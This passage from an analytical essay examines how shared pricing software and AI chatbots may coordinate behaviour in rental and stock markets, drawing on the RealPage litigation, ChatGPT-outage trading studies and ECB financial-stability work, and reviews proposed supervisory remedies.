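Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether real landlords behaved this way, using annual rents and occupancy for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used archived surveys, press releases and social media to find out when management companies adopted the software. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged less than similar buildings and had fewer empty flats, so it seems to have helped landlords respond to a weak market. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings that used it charged more than similar buildings and had more empty flats.

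Higher rents in a recovery could mean either that landlords responded faster or that they were coordinating, so Calder-Wang and Kim also compared neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged more and had more empty flats, as in the invented city. They then modelled how tenants in ten cities choose flats, and found that the rents fitted better with users of the same program maximising their combined profit than with each landlord maximising its own. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of two rival programs, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options, before RealPage bought Lease Rent Options in 2017.

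They estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month per flat in 2019. *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing*, by the White House Council of Economic Advisers (2024), found a larger effect. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* gives it as $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. The two estimates cover different years, and neither team could inspect the algorithm. Sharing information might also change the rents landlords charge, even if they don't collude. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effects of information sharing and collusion.

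The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, and later added six property management companies as defendants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleges that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competing buildings, but would recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. According to the statement, RealPage and the landlords knew that the software aligned their prices, and talked about a rising tide that lifts all ships. If the landlords knew this, they do not meet Biggs's condition that people in a self-fulfilling prophecy mistake their own effect for a fact about the world. Tenants and outside analysts might still have mistaken the recommended rent for the market rent.

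Some terms of RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department weaken the shared opinion. RealPage may not use competitors' private data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions, and may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. Other terms weaken landlords' automatic response. RealPage may not stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one. If the software accepts recommendations automatically, each landlord must choose the settings. The software must also be able to go as far below its floor as above its ceiling.

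These terms still allow thousands of landlords to use one company's models, trained on their pooled older data. If the models learned from years when rents moved together, a 12-month delay in the data will not remove what they learned. The terms on rejecting recommendations may therefore matter more, because in the invented city each landlord would gain by charging less than the software recommends.

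A judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in 2026, according to WSOC-TV. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued. In a separate case, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The companies that settled denied all the allegations, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settlements therefore do not establish that the software raised rents, and the economists' estimates remain the best evidence that it did.

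### Shares

When ChatGPT stops working, investors who rely on it must trade without it or wait. Economists treat these outages as natural experiments because a technical fault at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives investors no information about other companies' prospects. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading*, found that trading volume fell during outages. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Cheng and colleagues conclude that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run.

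WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes another study that used outages. Small investors' trades began to follow an AI measure of sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and stopped during outages. Short sellers, who bet that prices will fall, had followed the same measure before ChatGPT existed.

These results show that investors use the chatbot, but they might use it to reach different conclusions. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests whether the chatbot makes investors trade alike. It examines 21 outages that overlapped with American trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing each five-minute interval with the same minutes on the five previous trading days. The data cover 2,340 companies whose shares are popular with small investors.

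Small investors traded 5.6 percent less during outages, and measures of disagreement among investors rose. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 17 percent of the variation in returns across the market on the comparison days, but 11.4 percent during outages. Volatility, meaning how much prices fluctuate, fell by 9 percent, and the market-wide part of it fell by 27.5 percent.

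He also looked at what happened after small investors sold heavily. While ChatGPT was working, prices tended to keep falling for about 15 minutes, then rebounded over the next few days. During outages this pattern disappeared. He interprets the pattern as a shared overreaction. An investor who sold on the chatbot's advice would often have thought it correct ten minutes later but wrong by the end of the week.

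The evidence for that interpretation is weak. Most of the differences between outages and normal trading after heavy selling are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the study found no comparable short-term pattern for buying. If ChatGPT were leading many investors to trade in the same direction, small investors' trades should have been more lopsided when it was working. The study found no significant difference in lopsidedness, only a steadier balance between buying and selling. It also had no data on what investors asked or what ChatGPT answered, so the common pattern may have come from people reading the same news faster.

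A chatbot might also strengthen a sentiment that investors already share. Professor Wu of CUHK Business School in Hong Kong studied the questions investors put to an AI platform and concluded that its answers mostly repeat existing market sentiment. Wu warns that users who trust these answers might act on them and push the price up. The extra demand would then seem to confirm the sentiment, although the company would be no stronger.

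None of these studies examines whether a company did worse because its shares fell during such an episode. A share price that recovers in a few days would rarely raise a company's borrowing costs, so the chatbot's effect on shares looks more like the temporary price pressure from insurers' forced selling than a self-fulfilling downgrade.

### How many people rely on AI, and on whose

*Experts urge caution about using ChatGPT to pick stocks* (Edwards, 2025) reports that 13 percent of the 11,000 small investors surveyed by the trading platform eToro used chatbots to choose shares. It also cites surveys in which more than 40 percent used AI to inform their investment decisions. Many more people may read a chatbot's summary of a company's results than ask it what to buy. According to the same article, ChatGPT had an estimated 77 percent of the traffic to the 60 leading AI tools in April 2025,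 so most of these investors were probably consulting one company's models.

Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which the ECB published in November, found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). About 20 percent of all EU enterprises used some form of AI in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year. American surveys show more AI use in finance than in manufacturing, although the study warns that surveys with different definitions are not directly comparable.

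In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB also warns about heavy reliance on a few outside providers. Two banks that use AI for entirely different tasks may still depend on the same model, or run their models on computers rented from the same cloud service.

These figures count users of AI, but the danger depends on the decisions they make with it. A bank that uses AI to summarise emails counts as an adopter, as does one that lets a model refuse loans. Meng and Chen's proposed measure of self-reinforcement requires knowing what share of institutions act on AI signals and how similar those signals are. The danger also differs between fraud detection and credit scoring, because a blocked card payment rarely makes the customer a worse borrower, whereas many lenders refusing the same company might bankrupt it.

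The available figures show even less about how often an output leads straight to an action. The ECB study cites data from the chatbot site of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Automation, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the AI, rose from 27 percent of task-related conversations in January 2025 to 39 percent in August. Most of these tasks have nothing to do with finance, and a user who delegates a task may still check the result before acting on it.

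A person's formal approval also does not mean that anyone has really made a decision. RealPage's customers could reject any recommendation, yet they reportedly accepted at least four in five. A bank whose staff approved a model's refusals at that rate would have close to hard-wired reliance, even if its written policy gave the decision to a person. To detect this, a supervisor would need to know how often staff overrule the model and whether that rate changes in a crisis.

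### The run that nobody has documented

Supervisors have warned about AI herding for several years. An earlier ECB article, *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), said that widespread adoption could increase herding and make markets move together, and that concentrated suppliers could become too big to fail. Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance* quotes their explanation that if many institutions use a few providers to choose investments, "supply and demand for financial assets may be distorted systematically". The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report listed similar concerns, according to the summary in Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*.

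A sceptic can reply that nobody has yet documented a bank run or default caused by shared AI advice, and that even evidence of AI-induced herding among small investors is scarce. The field evidence partly supports this view, because the errors measured tend to fade. Home buyers mostly ignore an inflated Zestimate, and share prices recover within days of a shared overreaction.

But these are markets in which somebody profits by correcting the error. A buyer can choose another house, and a trader can buy shares that others have sold too cheaply. In the rent example, any landlord can also gain by charging less, but this correction seems to work poorly when most landlords accept the software's recommendations. A bank run lacks this correction because a depositor who thinks the others are wrong and leaves their money in the bank may lose it. We therefore can't infer much about deposits or short-term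 loans from evidence that errors fade in the housing and share markets.

To document an AI-driven run, an investigator would also need to know what depositors asked the chatbot and what it told them. AI companies hold those records, and neither the bank nor its supervisor would normally see them. Similarly, Moody's learned how common rating triggers were only when it asked companies after Enron's bankruptcy. If a chatbot called a bank weak and the bank failed a week later, most observers would conclude that the chatbot was right.

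This argument can be taken too far, since it would explain away any absence of evidence. Large AI-driven runs have probably not happened, because investigators examine sudden bank failures and would likely have found them, but small effects might have gone unnoticed.

### What supervisors propose

The ECB study recommends better data on how firms use AI and closer supervision of the most important providers. It also recommends that supervisors adjust the safeguards in financial markets and improve their own skills. The European Stability Mechanism, which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble, also asked for "vigilant monitoring" in a blog post (ESM, 2025). Other proposals are to make firms use different models, require kill switches and run joint simulations of herding. Some of these measures would act on the shared opinion, some on the automatic response and some on neither.

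The other measures depend on better data, although better data alone would not weaken the feedback. The closest precedent is Moody's survey of rating triggers, which was useful because it covered what would happen after a downgrade rather than how many companies had ratings. A comparable survey of AI would ask each firm which model supplies a score, what happens when the score falls below a given level, and who can stop it. It would still miss company treasurers and households who ask a chatbot privately.

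According to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets requirements for the technology suppliers that financial firms depend on, and Britain gives regulators direct oversight of suppliers whose disruption could affect several institutions. These rules mainly address service failures, and preventing those failures might increase herding, since share prices in He's data were less volatile when ChatGPT was down.

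Such oversight could still affect the shared opinion if it covered changes to the models. When Zillow updated its algorithm, most homes in three cities got a new value at about the same time, and sellers responded. An update to a widely used credit model could lower thousands of scores overnight, although nothing about the borrowers had changed. Supervisors could require the provider to introduce such an update gradually, or to test beforehand how many borrowers would fall below lenders' cutoffs.

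Requiring firms to use different models directly targets their shared judgment, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. The rent study supports it, since landlords seemed to coordinate with users of the same program but not with users of its rival. That may be because each program had its own data or customers, however, rather than because the two programs assessed the market differently. When Ross and colleagues gave trading scenarios to language models, models from different companies were about as similar as models from the same company. A supervisor would therefore need to measure how often models are wrong together, since counting suppliers would not reveal this.

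Market safeguards and kill switches interrupt the automatic response. If the safeguards halt trading when prices fall sharply, they would give people time to ask whether a wave of automatic selling made sense, but they would do less for bank deposits or loan renewals, which do not pass through an exchange. A kill switch lets a firm or a supervisor turn off an AI system that is making things worse, much as the ECB suspended its rating limit in 2020. Like that suspension, it requires authority over the system.

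Firms would also need a fallback for when a model is turned off. If every lender's software refuses all new loans when the score is missing, the kill switch will cause the credit freeze it was meant to prevent. The fallback would need to keep loans going, for example by continuing each borrower's last terms for a month, and fallbacks should differ enough that firms don't all do the same thing on the same day.

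In a joint simulation, supervisors would give several firms' systems the same bad news and see whether they all sold or withdrew at once. This would show how shared opinions and automatic rules combine, which no firm can learn by testing only its own system. But the results could depend heavily on the wording of the news and the models tested, as they did in the experiments with AI drivers and depositors, so supervisors would have to vary both and repeat the exercise whenever a provider changed its model. They would also need to include the firms' actual rules, since automatic risk limits caused most of the damage in Kohli's simulation.
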